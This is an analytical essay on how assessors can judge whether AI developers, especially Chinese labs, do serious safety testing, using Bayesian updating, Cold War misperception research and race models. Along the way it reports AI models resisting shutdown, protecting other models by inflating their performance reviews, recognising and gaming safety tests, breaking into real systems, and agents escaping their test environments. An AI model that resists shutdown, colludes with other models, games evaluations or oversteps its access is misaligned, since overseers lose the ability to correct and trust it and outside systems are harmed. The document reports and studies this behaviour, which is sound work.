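| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |
| OpenAI o3 | Notified of shutdown during a task | 79% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because the tests were different and one added instruction cut V4.1 Flash's figure by about 95%. That drop suggests the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no strong objection to being turned off. This is only partly reassuring, because in another test the same model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions told it not to interfere.

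Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found a related behaviour in all seven models they tested, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The models acted to protect other AI models from being shut down, for example by inflating those models' performance reviews. Four of the models tested came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and three from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If models from careful and careless developers all do this, then finding it in a Chinese model is little evidence that its developer was careless (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), though it is still a reason to worry about the model.

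### Models that recognise a test

In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety testing company in Singapore, measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It used a test developed by Anthropic, which places a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. The Next Web reported scores of nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

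The Next Web says that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in most cases. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026), who interviewed Neo Research's founder, defines the measure only as recognition. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To show that recognition changes behaviour, a tester would need to vary how realistic the same scenario is and see whether the model acts differently.

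A high score is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careless, and Anthropic's score was the highest. Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. Chow reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the American level in a few months, as their general abilities improved. The Information describes a similar pattern at Anthropic, whose Mythos model more often mentioned being tested than its predecessors did.

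Good results are harder to trust when a model can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model says it recognises the test in 60% of runs and misbehaves in 5% of all runs. If it always behaves well when it recognises the test, all its misbehaviour comes from the other 40% of runs, where the rate is 5/40, or 12.5%. The rate when it doesn't recognise the test could be higher still, because it may sometimes recognise the test without saying so.

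This problem affects the best American models as much as any others. Ivanov points out in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. An assessor in Beijing or Washington would be right to treat a clean result for Claude with some caution.

Bad results are also hard to interpret. A model that recognises a scenario as made up may misbehave because the story seems to call for it. Both Concordia AI and Fangcun AI warned that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise the tests, so the 40% shutdown figure could overstate or understate what the model would do in real use.

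### Copied behaviour and the language of the test

Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of another company's model, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Just Security. If he is right, some of K3's behaviour may have come from Anthropic. K3 might refuse a dangerous request because Moonshot worked on its safety, or because it learned from examples in which Claude refused. The model would refuse in both cases, but Moonshot would deserve much less credit in the second.

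An unusual habit is easier to trace to its source. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3, when run through biology benchmarks, constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model, which makes distillation a less likely explanation. It seems more likely that Moonshot trained K3 heavily on tasks with automatic scoring. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot tests for dangerous capabilities.

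A test result in one language may not hold in another. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have underestimated how much political training the model had received. Refusals of dangerous requests may also vary between languages, so a tester who finds a weakness in English should check whether it appears in Chinese before blaming the developer's whole approach to safety.

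### Misbehaviour at a company that does a lot of safety work

A model's bad behaviour can be a misleading guide to its developer's safety effort, and Anthropic's own models are an example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

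Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these cases.

Anthropic had the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, but its safety work didn't prevent the behaviour. The incidents also happened because Anthropic's models were undergoing hacking tests, and a company that never ran such tests would have had no such incidents to report.

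The configuration mistake is still evidence about Anthropic's practice. A company that tests whether its models can hack should make sure they can't reach real targets, which is much easier than making a model behave well in every situation. An assessor in Beijing could fairly conclude that Anthropic's containment was poor. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this incident alone that Anthropic neglects safety, or to conclude the same about a Chinese company from a similar one.

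### Results that do reveal something about practice

A careful developer is much less likely to leave some faults in place than others. The best evidence of carelessness is a weakness that was already public, could do serious harm, was easy to reduce, and remained after the developer had time to act.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, it refused every direct harmful request they made through DeepSeek's own service but still had a publicly known weakness of the earlier V3.2 model. Neo Research found that V4 Pro was also open to an attack that had been public for three years. According to The Next Web, Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max both resisted that attack, so other Chinese companies had dealt with it.

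Most of the usual excuses for leaving a weakness in place don't apply here. Struppek and colleagues used the hosted service, where DeepSeek could have added filters. The model refused direct requests, which shows that DeepSeek didn't want it to help with them, and checking a new model against the old one's published weaknesses takes very little time. If 60% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones would leave such a weakness in place, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a 50% chance of carelessness rises to about 86%. These percentages are guesses, and the conclusion covers only how DeepSeek protected that version against misuse. It shows much less about whether the company tested for loss of control.

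DeepSeek may have thought such fixes were pointless because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. That would be a reason to put less work into training the model to refuse, but it wouldn't excuse leaving the hosted service exposed.

DeepSeek's later models reflect better on the company. Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one, and AsiaOne reports that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in tests of blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Comparing a company's models with its own earlier ones removes some confounders, especially when the same tester examines both. The improvement suggests that DeepSeek did some deliberate safety work between April and August, possibly in response to public criticism, though attackers could still get around much of it.

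The timing of a test is also evidence about a developer's practice. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 13 August, and Concordia AI published its test results in late November, too late to affect the original release. According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), Tencent had two outside companies test its Hy4 model before release. That is better evidence that a bad result might have changed the release decision, although it doesn't show that Tencent would have accepted a delay.

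Outside testers can try the old attacks on DeepSeek's next weights as soon as they come out. If the attacks still work, DeepSeek will have either skipped the safeguards-off tests that its December policy requires or released the model knowing about the weakness.

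## Combining the evidence without assuming the answer

An assessor who has gathered a company's promises, test results and public statements still has to turn them into one judgement. "Careful or careless" is too crude for this. It is better to compare three hypotheses:

- A: The developer tests seriously, and the results govern what it releases.
- B: The developer tests, but the results rarely change a release.
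- C: The developer barely tests.

The difference between B and C matters in practice because a warning from abroad might help a company that barely tests and may not know its model is dangerous. A company that ignores its own results already knows, so it needs a stronger reason to act.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has published no test results for its latest model. It has a detailed policy on when it will release a model, and outside testers have found the model's safeguards weak. The assessor estimates how probable each finding would be under each hypothesis. The figures are invented.

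| Finding | A: results govern release | B: results rarely matter | C: barely tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published results | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Detailed release policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weak safeguards | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Even a serious company will often keep quiet in a country where few others publish, so A gets 0.6 for silence. A company that barely tests has almost nothing to publish and will rarely write a long policy.

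Multiplying down each column gives 0.09 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.0665 for C. If the assessor starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses, dividing each product by their total (0.2765) gives final probabilities of about 33% for A, 43% for B and 24% for C.

Another assessor accepts every figure in the table but starts with 5% for A, 15% for B and 80% for C. Multiplying each product by its starting probability (the prior) and dividing by the new total gives about 6% for A, 24% for B and 70% for C. The next table shows how both assessors' probabilities change with the evidence.

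| Evidence so far | Equal priors (A / B / C) | Suspicious priors (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 33% / 33% | 5% / 15% / 80% |
| No published results | 26% / 34% / 40% | 3% / 13% / 84% |
| And a detailed policy | 47% / 38% / 15% | 12% / 28% / 60% |
| And weak safeguards | 33% / 43% / 24% | 6% / 24% / 70% |

The evidence lowered both assessors' estimates of C by about ten percentage points. They still disagree widely, entirely because they started from different estimates. The suspicious assessor therefore has to explain the starting estimate of 80%. It might be based on the record of similar companies. But if it is based on this company's failure to publish, the assessor has counted that failure twice, once in the prior and once in the table.

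### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the figures is correct only if the findings are independent within each hypothesis. For example, among companies that barely test, those with weak safeguards must be just as likely to publish as the others. Findings about real AI companies often aren't independent in this way.

Suppose an outside index gives the company a failing grade for risk assessment, mainly because the company has published nothing. If the assessor treats the grade as new evidence and gives it the same likelihoods as the silence, the probability of C rises from 24% to 30%, even though the grade mostly reflects silence the assessor has already counted. The assessor should leave the grade out, or count only what the graders learned from other sources.

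Overlap can also make a company look worse than it should. A company that has tested its model and found weak safeguards has a motive to hide the results, so weak safeguards should be more common among companies that test and stay silent than among those that test and publish. A company that barely tests has no results to hide. To allow for this, the assessor might raise the likelihood of weak safeguards to 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and leave C at 0.7. The probabilities are then 36% for A, 44% for B and 20% for C.

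Before adding a piece of evidence, an assessor can ask how surprising it would be to someone who already knew everything else in the file. If it would be expected under every hypothesis, it adds almost nothing.

### How a presumption escapes the evidence

Evidence can still persuade the suspicious assessor in the example, who starts out thinking C 16 times as likely as A. The detailed policy is five times as likely under A as under C, so two independent findings of that strength would make A more likely than C.

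Under a presumption of carelessness, an assessor assumes that a rival skips safety work unless it proves otherwise. The presumption can become much harder to overturn if the assessor adjusts the likelihoods to protect the prior. For example, the assessor may respond to a finding by saying that any company would have done the same. This is sometimes right, as with a registration that the law requires of every company. But if the assessor says it about every finding, each likelihood ratio is 1, and an 80% chance of carelessness stays at 80% however much evidence arrives.

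Applying this response only to good news skews the estimate more. Suppose the suspicious assessor decides that any company could have written the detailed policy, but keeps the original figures for silence and weak safeguards. The assessor's probability of C then rises from 80% to 89%. Even the assessor who started with equal priors would reach 53% instead of 24%.

Some assessors go further and treat good news as a sign of deception. A manager who believes an employee is lazy can make the same mistake. If she goes home at five, he thinks she is avoiding work, and if she stays until eight, he thinks she is hiding how little she did during the day. These can't both be evidence that she is lazy, because if lazy employees stay late more often than hard-working ones, they must leave at five less often, so leaving at five should improve his opinion of her.

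The same rule applies to an AI company's safety policy. An assessor may believe that careless companies publish detailed policies more often than careful ones, to mislead foreigners, but must then count the lack of a policy in a company's favour. An assessor who would have criticised DeepSeek for having no policy can't also treat the policy it published in December 2026 as evidence of carelessness.

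### John Foster Dulles and the Soviet Union

Political psychologists call this kind of thinking the inherent bad faith model. People who think this way interpret even an opponent's conciliatory acts as weakness or trickery. The idea comes from the political scientist Ole Holsti's research on John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) noted that leaders act on their image of another country, which may be inaccurate, and asked how Dulles's general beliefs had shaped his image of the Soviet Union.

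Holsti analysed the public statements Dulles made about the Soviet Union while in office. He scored them on how hostile and how successful Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong he thought the country was, and how good or bad he thought it was overall.

Holsti found that Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed when he saw Soviet policy as less hostile. It should have improved if he had been learning about Soviet intentions from Soviet behaviour. Dulles tended to see less hostility when he thought the Soviet Union was weak or failing, so he could explain a friendly act as forced on Moscow by weakness, without changing his mind about what Soviet leaders wanted.

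This pattern doesn't prove Dulles wrong, since Soviet leaders may really have been friendlier when they were weak. Holsti also studied only one man, and a politician's public statements may differ from his private opinions. After the Geneva summit of 1955, Dulles told the president in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* that his draft speech was "unnecessarily somber" and listed recent progress, including the Korean armistice and the treaty that restored Austria's independence. So Dulles could see that relations had improved, though the letter doesn't show that he credited Soviet leaders with good intentions.

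Government archives allow a better test of whether Dulles misjudged Moscow. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) uses them to study nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States. In May 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a cut of 1.2 million men to his armed forces, after a cut of 640,000 the previous August. American officials were surprised because they had expected Soviet generals to resist cutting their large conventional army, which was the Soviets' greatest military advantage.

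The Soviet troop cut surprised American officials but didn't lead them to reconsider Soviet intentions. President Eisenhower thought Moscow was only copying his policy of relying on nuclear weapons and fewer soldiers. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy needed the workers, and that the cut was meant to weaken support for rearming West Germany. A newspaper quoted by Taiwan Today recalled him saying he would rather have the Russians on guard duty than making atomic bombs. American intelligence expected the smaller army to be more effective.

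Bowen concludes that they misread the cut. Dulles was partly right about Khrushchev's motives, since Khrushchev did want to spend less on the army and more on the economy. But Khrushchev also wanted to reduce tension with the United States, and Dulles treated the economic motive as if it ruled this one out.

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examines a related habit in his public arguments.

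In the article's three cases, including the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. Someone who reasons like this can take Soviet restraint as proof that American firmness works, and Soviet aggression as proof that America needs to be firmer.

Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin died. Even that June, according to Bowen, Dulles called Khrushchev the most dangerous Soviet leader since the revolution. American officials interpreted the later Soviet troop cuts of 1960 and 1988 more accurately, so a hostile image can give way to evidence.

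### Why sensible people misread their rivals

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought such mistakes were common and usually had little to do with stupidity or malice. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he argues that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and at first they often mistook them for normal cards. Once they had correctly identified one, they recognised others much faster.

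People also overlook that evidence for their own theory may fit another theory equally well. In 1940 the British detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the blockade into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships on their way to invade Norway would at first have followed the same course, and the invasion came as a surprise. Jervis thinks the British should have been less confident in their interpretation, though he doesn't think it was foolish. An assessor who takes a company's silence as confirmation that it never tests makes a similar mistake.

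He also hypothesizes that people can keep an image of a rival more easily if the contrary evidence arrives piece by piece, because they can dismiss each piece as unimportant or treat it as an exception. Suppose ten independent findings arrive over two years, each 1.5 times as likely if a company tests seriously as if it barely tests. The suspicious assessor, who began by thinking C 16 times as likely as A, could reasonably call any one of them weak. But together they multiply the odds of A against C by about 58, making A more than three times as likely. An assessor should therefore return to the original prior from time to time and update on all the evidence together.

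Jervis also suggests that governments overestimate their own influence when a rival does what they want, and blame the rival's internal character when it doesn't. American officials might credit their own pressure when a Chinese company adopts a safety policy, and blame the Chinese system when a company releases a dangerous model. Officials in Beijing could do the same with an American company, and neither government would learn much about the company it was judging.

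### When suspicion is rational

A hawk could fairly reply that secretive rivals deserve suspicion. Soviet leaders gave the Americans good reason to doubt their troop cuts. Bowen reports that Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, complained that Moscow had never given detailed figures for its forces. Without them, nobody in Washington could tell how large the Soviet army was after the 640,000 men had left it. The New Republic's *Thoughts on Negotiating With Russia* adds that Moscow proposed for years that the major powers cut their forces by a third, without offering any way to establish how large those forces were. It argues that some Soviet statements about the size of Soviet forces must have been untrue.

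Jervis accepts much of this argument. If someone has good grounds to think a state is aggressive, it is logical to be suspicious of what that state does. He points out that scientists also protect well-supported theories from awkward observations, and are usually right to. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. Stars shouldn't move that way, so he crossed out the first observation and put a question mark beside the second. He missed the chance to discover Neptune, but an astronomer who abandoned his theories after every odd measurement would make no progress.

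Being right doesn't show that someone weighed the evidence well. Jervis observes that Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous Nazi act into his own beliefs, just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. Presuming that a rival is careful also requires as much evidence as presuming the opposite. Jervis criticises scholars who blamed the Cold War on mutual misunderstanding, because they assumed that the Soviet Union was acting out of fear and offered little evidence for it. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, likewise warned Americans against unrealistic expectations of Moscow.

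An AI company's secrecy can justify a suspicious prior and likelihood ratios close to 1 for claims that outsiders can't check, such as an anonymous report of private testing. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss results that outsiders can reproduce from a model's downloaded weights, because the company can't easily fake such results.

Jervis also acknowledges that correcting an exaggerated view of a rival's hostility might not always serve a country's interests, since misplaced trust could be disastrous. But that risk is a reason for the country to take precautions sooner, not to raise its estimate of how careless the rival is.

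### Checks on the assessor

Intelligence agencies have for decades trained analysts to guard against such errors. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), published by the CIA, has a chapter on analysis of competing hypotheses. In this method, the analyst lists the possible explanations and judges how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them, much as in the worked example.

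Tests of the method have had disappointing results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had recently trained in it with analysts who had not. The trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), 50 analysts were randomly assigned to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some steps, and there was only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

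*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* was more encouraging, since the method reduced the bias for at least some participants. Participants' existing beliefs didn't affect whether they classed evidence as confirming or disconfirming, but participants gave the confirming evidence more weight. An assessor may therefore admit that a detailed safety policy counts in the rival's favour and still give it too little weight. Filling in a table won't prevent this if the assessor chooses the numbers after seeing the evidence.

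It is safer to choose the probabilities beforehand. Jervis recommends deciding before events occur what would count for and against a theory, so that a surprise prompts a second look. Suppose the imaginary company has promised to publish test results with its next model. The assessor might write down a 0.9 probability that it will do so under A, 0.8 under B and 0.4 under C. The worked example ended with probabilities of 33% for A, 43% for B and 24% for C. From there, publication would lower the probability of C to 13%, while a broken promise would raise it to 55%. If both outcomes would raise the probability of C, the figures contain a mistake.

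A second team should argue for the opposite conclusion. A team in Washington might build the best case that DeepSeek tests seriously, and one in Beijing might do the same for OpenAI. Jervis thinks people who argue the opposing case do it better if they believe it. Before the Cuban missile crisis, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis suggests that only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice that the cargo was probably missiles. A second team costs money and causes arguments, so it makes most sense for judgements where a mistake would have serious consequences.

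Assessors should judge their own country's laboratories on the same kinds of evidence they use to judge the rival's. If an American assessor treats the lack of published dangerous-capability tests in 2025 as strong evidence against DeepSeek, they should treat the same gap at xAI as equally strong evidence. The assessor can still rate xAI higher, but has to point to something in its record that justifies the difference. A colleague can help enforce this by removing the names of companies and countries from the files before anyone grades them. Some details will still identify a company, but the exercise can reveal a double standard.

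Each company also needs its own estimate, separate from the one for its state. Jervis argues that people see their rivals as more centralised and coordinated than they are. He notes that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to think the other party is more disciplined. Tencent's decision to have outsiders test a model before release is evidence about Tencent, and should only slightly change an estimate for Moonshot. Whether Beijing would make either company act on a bad test result is a separate question, with different evidence. Beijing should likewise judge Anthropic, xAI and the White House separately.

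Assessors should state how confident they are in each estimate and why. The 24% chance that the imaginary company barely tests depends heavily on the guess that only 10% of companies that barely test would write a detailed release policy. If 30% of them would, the chance rises to 49%. An honest assessor would report both figures, say that confidence is low and explain which guess makes the difference.

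The estimate should also include its date and the model version it covers. An assessor who finished reviewing DeepSeek on 2 December 2026 would have missed its new release policy, which came a day later.

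## Does a careless rival justify taking shortcuts?

Suppose an assessor has weighed the evidence and concluded that the rival is probably careless. Some politicians and executives would say that their own country can't then afford to be careful. Thompson often hears a related argument from people who discuss AI safety:

1. America must slow down, or it may build a machine that nobody can control.
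2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't.
4. So America can't.

These lines concern only the pace of development, so somebody could accept all four and still test every model before release. An argument for taking shortcuts in safety work needs different premises:

- The rival skips safety work.
- Skipping it makes a developer faster.
- Losing to the rival would be worse than the added risk of an accident.
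- Taking shortcuts would change who wins.

An official who thinks each of the four premises is 70% likely and independent of the others should put the chance that all four are true at 24%. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, so the premises need testing for both countries.

### Does the rival skip safety work?

In a CBS interview in late 2026, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulation to leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he also said China had no such restrictions. But China does restrict its developers through its registration rules for public models.

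Trump's defenders could reply that these rules mainly concern political content, not weapons or loss of control. That is a fair point about the law, but the premise is about what companies do, and the companies' silence about testing is only weak evidence of their conduct.

A rival's carelessness can justify shortcuts only if the careless company is the one that might win. If Alibaba skipped its tests, DeepSeek would be no faster, so it would be a mistake to cite Alibaba's carelessness as a reason to take shortcuts in a race against DeepSeek. Beijing would make the same mistake if it used xAI's failing grade to justify shortcuts in a race against Anthropic. The skipped work also has to be slow. A developer that never checks a new model against last year's jailbreaks may save only a day or two.

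### How much time does safety work take?

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6. He puts the annual budgets of the outside testers METR and Apollo Research at about $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train.

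People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the true increase in training costs to about 1%. He adds another 1% for demands that campaigners might make next, such as outside audits. By his estimate, America has ten times as much computing power as China, and a 2% increase in training costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

The writer Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, but thinks spending on testing is a poor measure of how much safety work slows AI development. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and he believes they slow the company down by much more than that. Safety reviews could likewise keep engineers waiting and deter talented recruits. Lost speed would matter most if AI were improving itself, because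 a short delay could then grow into a large gap.

Krishnan has a point about friction, but he doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he grants that they also prevent expensive mistakes. Even if Alexander's total were ten times too low, the resulting 20% increase in costs would still leave America with an advantage of more than eight to one in computing power.

The objection is more serious if the lead is measured in time. Suppose America is six months ahead, and safety tests delay each of three successive models by three weeks. If all other work stopped during the tests, the delays would use up nine weeks, about a third of the lead. Developers usually keep building the next model while they test the current one, so the real loss should be smaller.

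Shortcuts can also slow a developer down. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. This is one company's bad year, and another developer might take the same risks without similar setbacks, but it makes it harder to assume that the less careful developer will finish first.

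An assessor should use the same estimate of these costs for both countries. An American who thinks testing would badly slow OpenAI should expect it to slow a careful Chinese company too. One who thinks testing takes little time or money can't also believe that Chinese companies gain much by skipping it. The only good reason to use different estimates is that the developers differ in size. A $25 million testing programme would add 10% to the cost of a model that cost $250 million to train, and a smaller percentage to that of a more expensive one, so a small developer in either country has more to gain from skipping the tests.

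### How bad would it be to lose?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September 2026 that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away from America on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains Bessent's reasoning in his interview with Thompson. On this reasoning, China might build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and use it to destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities, which would leave America permanently subservient. National security specialists call such dominance a "decisive strategic advantage".

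Sheehan agrees that the two countries have a reason to race, but he doubts that the winner would gain this kind of power. He says people who work on nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. Arbel and Tokson (2026) give one reason for doubt in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to a network, so hackers would struggle to disable them.

Arbel and Tokson also think a lead in AI would be short, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had one four months later. Countries have kept their lead in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, for decades, but those depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. An AI that improved itself could give a longer lead, though they expect its gains to diminish.

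On the other side, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. That argument holds even if no country can dominate permanently, because a government could do serious harm by using a lead of a year or two to break into other countries' power grids.

Krishnan thinks the answer depends on how powerful AI becomes. If it remains an ordinary technology, losing the race would leave America in Europe's position, which he considers tolerable. If it becomes something like a god, "losing is forever". But an accident with an AI that powerful might also be permanent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other advantage irrelevant.

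An example with invented numbers shows how much shortcuts would have to improve the chance of winning to be justified. Suppose that a careful America has an 80% chance of winning, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Shortcuts would raise the risk of catastrophe to 15%. Suppose also that a Chinese victory would be just as bad as a catastrophe, which is about the most favourable assumption for the race argument. A careful America then has a 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% chance of a good outcome. To do as well with shortcuts, it would need a 0.76 / 0.85 = 89% chance of winning. On these numbers, even if losing would be as terrible as Bessent says, shortcuts would be a mistake unless they raised the chance of winning by at least nine percentage points.

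On that extreme view, it hardly matters whether Chinese developers are careful. A Chinese victory would be a total loss even if Chinese AI were perfectly safe, so the developers' carelessness could matter only by making them faster. The question matters more to people who could accept a safe Chinese victory, because a careless winner might also cause a catastrophe.

### Would shortcuts change who wins?

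Parrack thinks the United States can go more slowly because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. A country with that advantage could use part of it for safety and stay ahead.

But China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies compete with one another, and American controls on chip exports might fail. The gap between American and Chinese models is also much narrower than the gap in computing power. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford figure of only 2.7%. With a gap that small, a short delay could change which country leads.

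Chip export policy affects America's lead far more than safety tests do. Alexander cites projections that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if America allowed sales of its advanced chips to China. An official who accepts chip sales but rejects a 2% testing cost must therefore object to testing for some reason other than protecting the lead.

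Rushing may also help the rival. Revell reports that Bessent told Congress Chinese firms distill American models (*Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did so through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If this is right, an American company that releases a model three months early also lets Chinese companies start copying it three months early. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give American laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

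The premise is easier to defend for a company that is slightly behind and has little money, because it has fewer other ways to catch up. That describes several Chinese developers better than OpenAI or Anthropic. American officials therefore have some reason to worry that Chinese companies will take shortcuts, but less reason to think American companies need to.

### When beliefs about the rival matter

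Even if all four premises are partly true, a government's best choice may or may not depend on what the rival does. Suppose two countries each choose whether to be careful, and one of them values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival is careful | The rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 4 | 0 |
| We are careless | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 4*p* on average. Being careless is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Being careful is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful.

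In an assurance game, a mistaken belief can be self-fulfilling. If both countries would rather be careful but each thinks the other has only a 50% chance of being careful, both will take shortcuts. Each will get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had been careful, and each will have the other's shortcuts as evidence that its suspicion was right.

Suppose instead that being the only careless side is worth 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world. Carelessness is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful, whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so proof that the rival was careful wouldn't change either side's choice. An enforceable agreement might, and expecting to deal with the same rival for years might too, since each side could punish the other's shortcuts later.

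Beliefs about the rival also stop mattering in a happier case, where safety work requires so little sacrifice that being careful alone is worth 2.5 instead of the 0 in the first table. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

Much of the disagreement about China is about which of these games the two countries are playing. Bessent's view of the stakes makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely, while Alexander's estimate of the costs makes it more likely that care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Only between these extremes does the choice to take shortcuts depend on the rival's safety practice, so a government that wants to use that practice as an excuse should first show that the payoffs are in that range.

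### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more detailed model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

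A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Winning would then be worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1), this limit equals the leader's lead. If the enmity is half as strong, the limit is twice as high, up to the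 maximum safety level of 1.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the same trade-off in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. If the two sides were level, it would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination, and would have "no options".

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. They were surprised to find that information about capabilities can also increase the danger. Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is 1/3, and the chance of disaster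 rises to 67%. With five teams instead of two, and no information, the chance of disaster is 80%.

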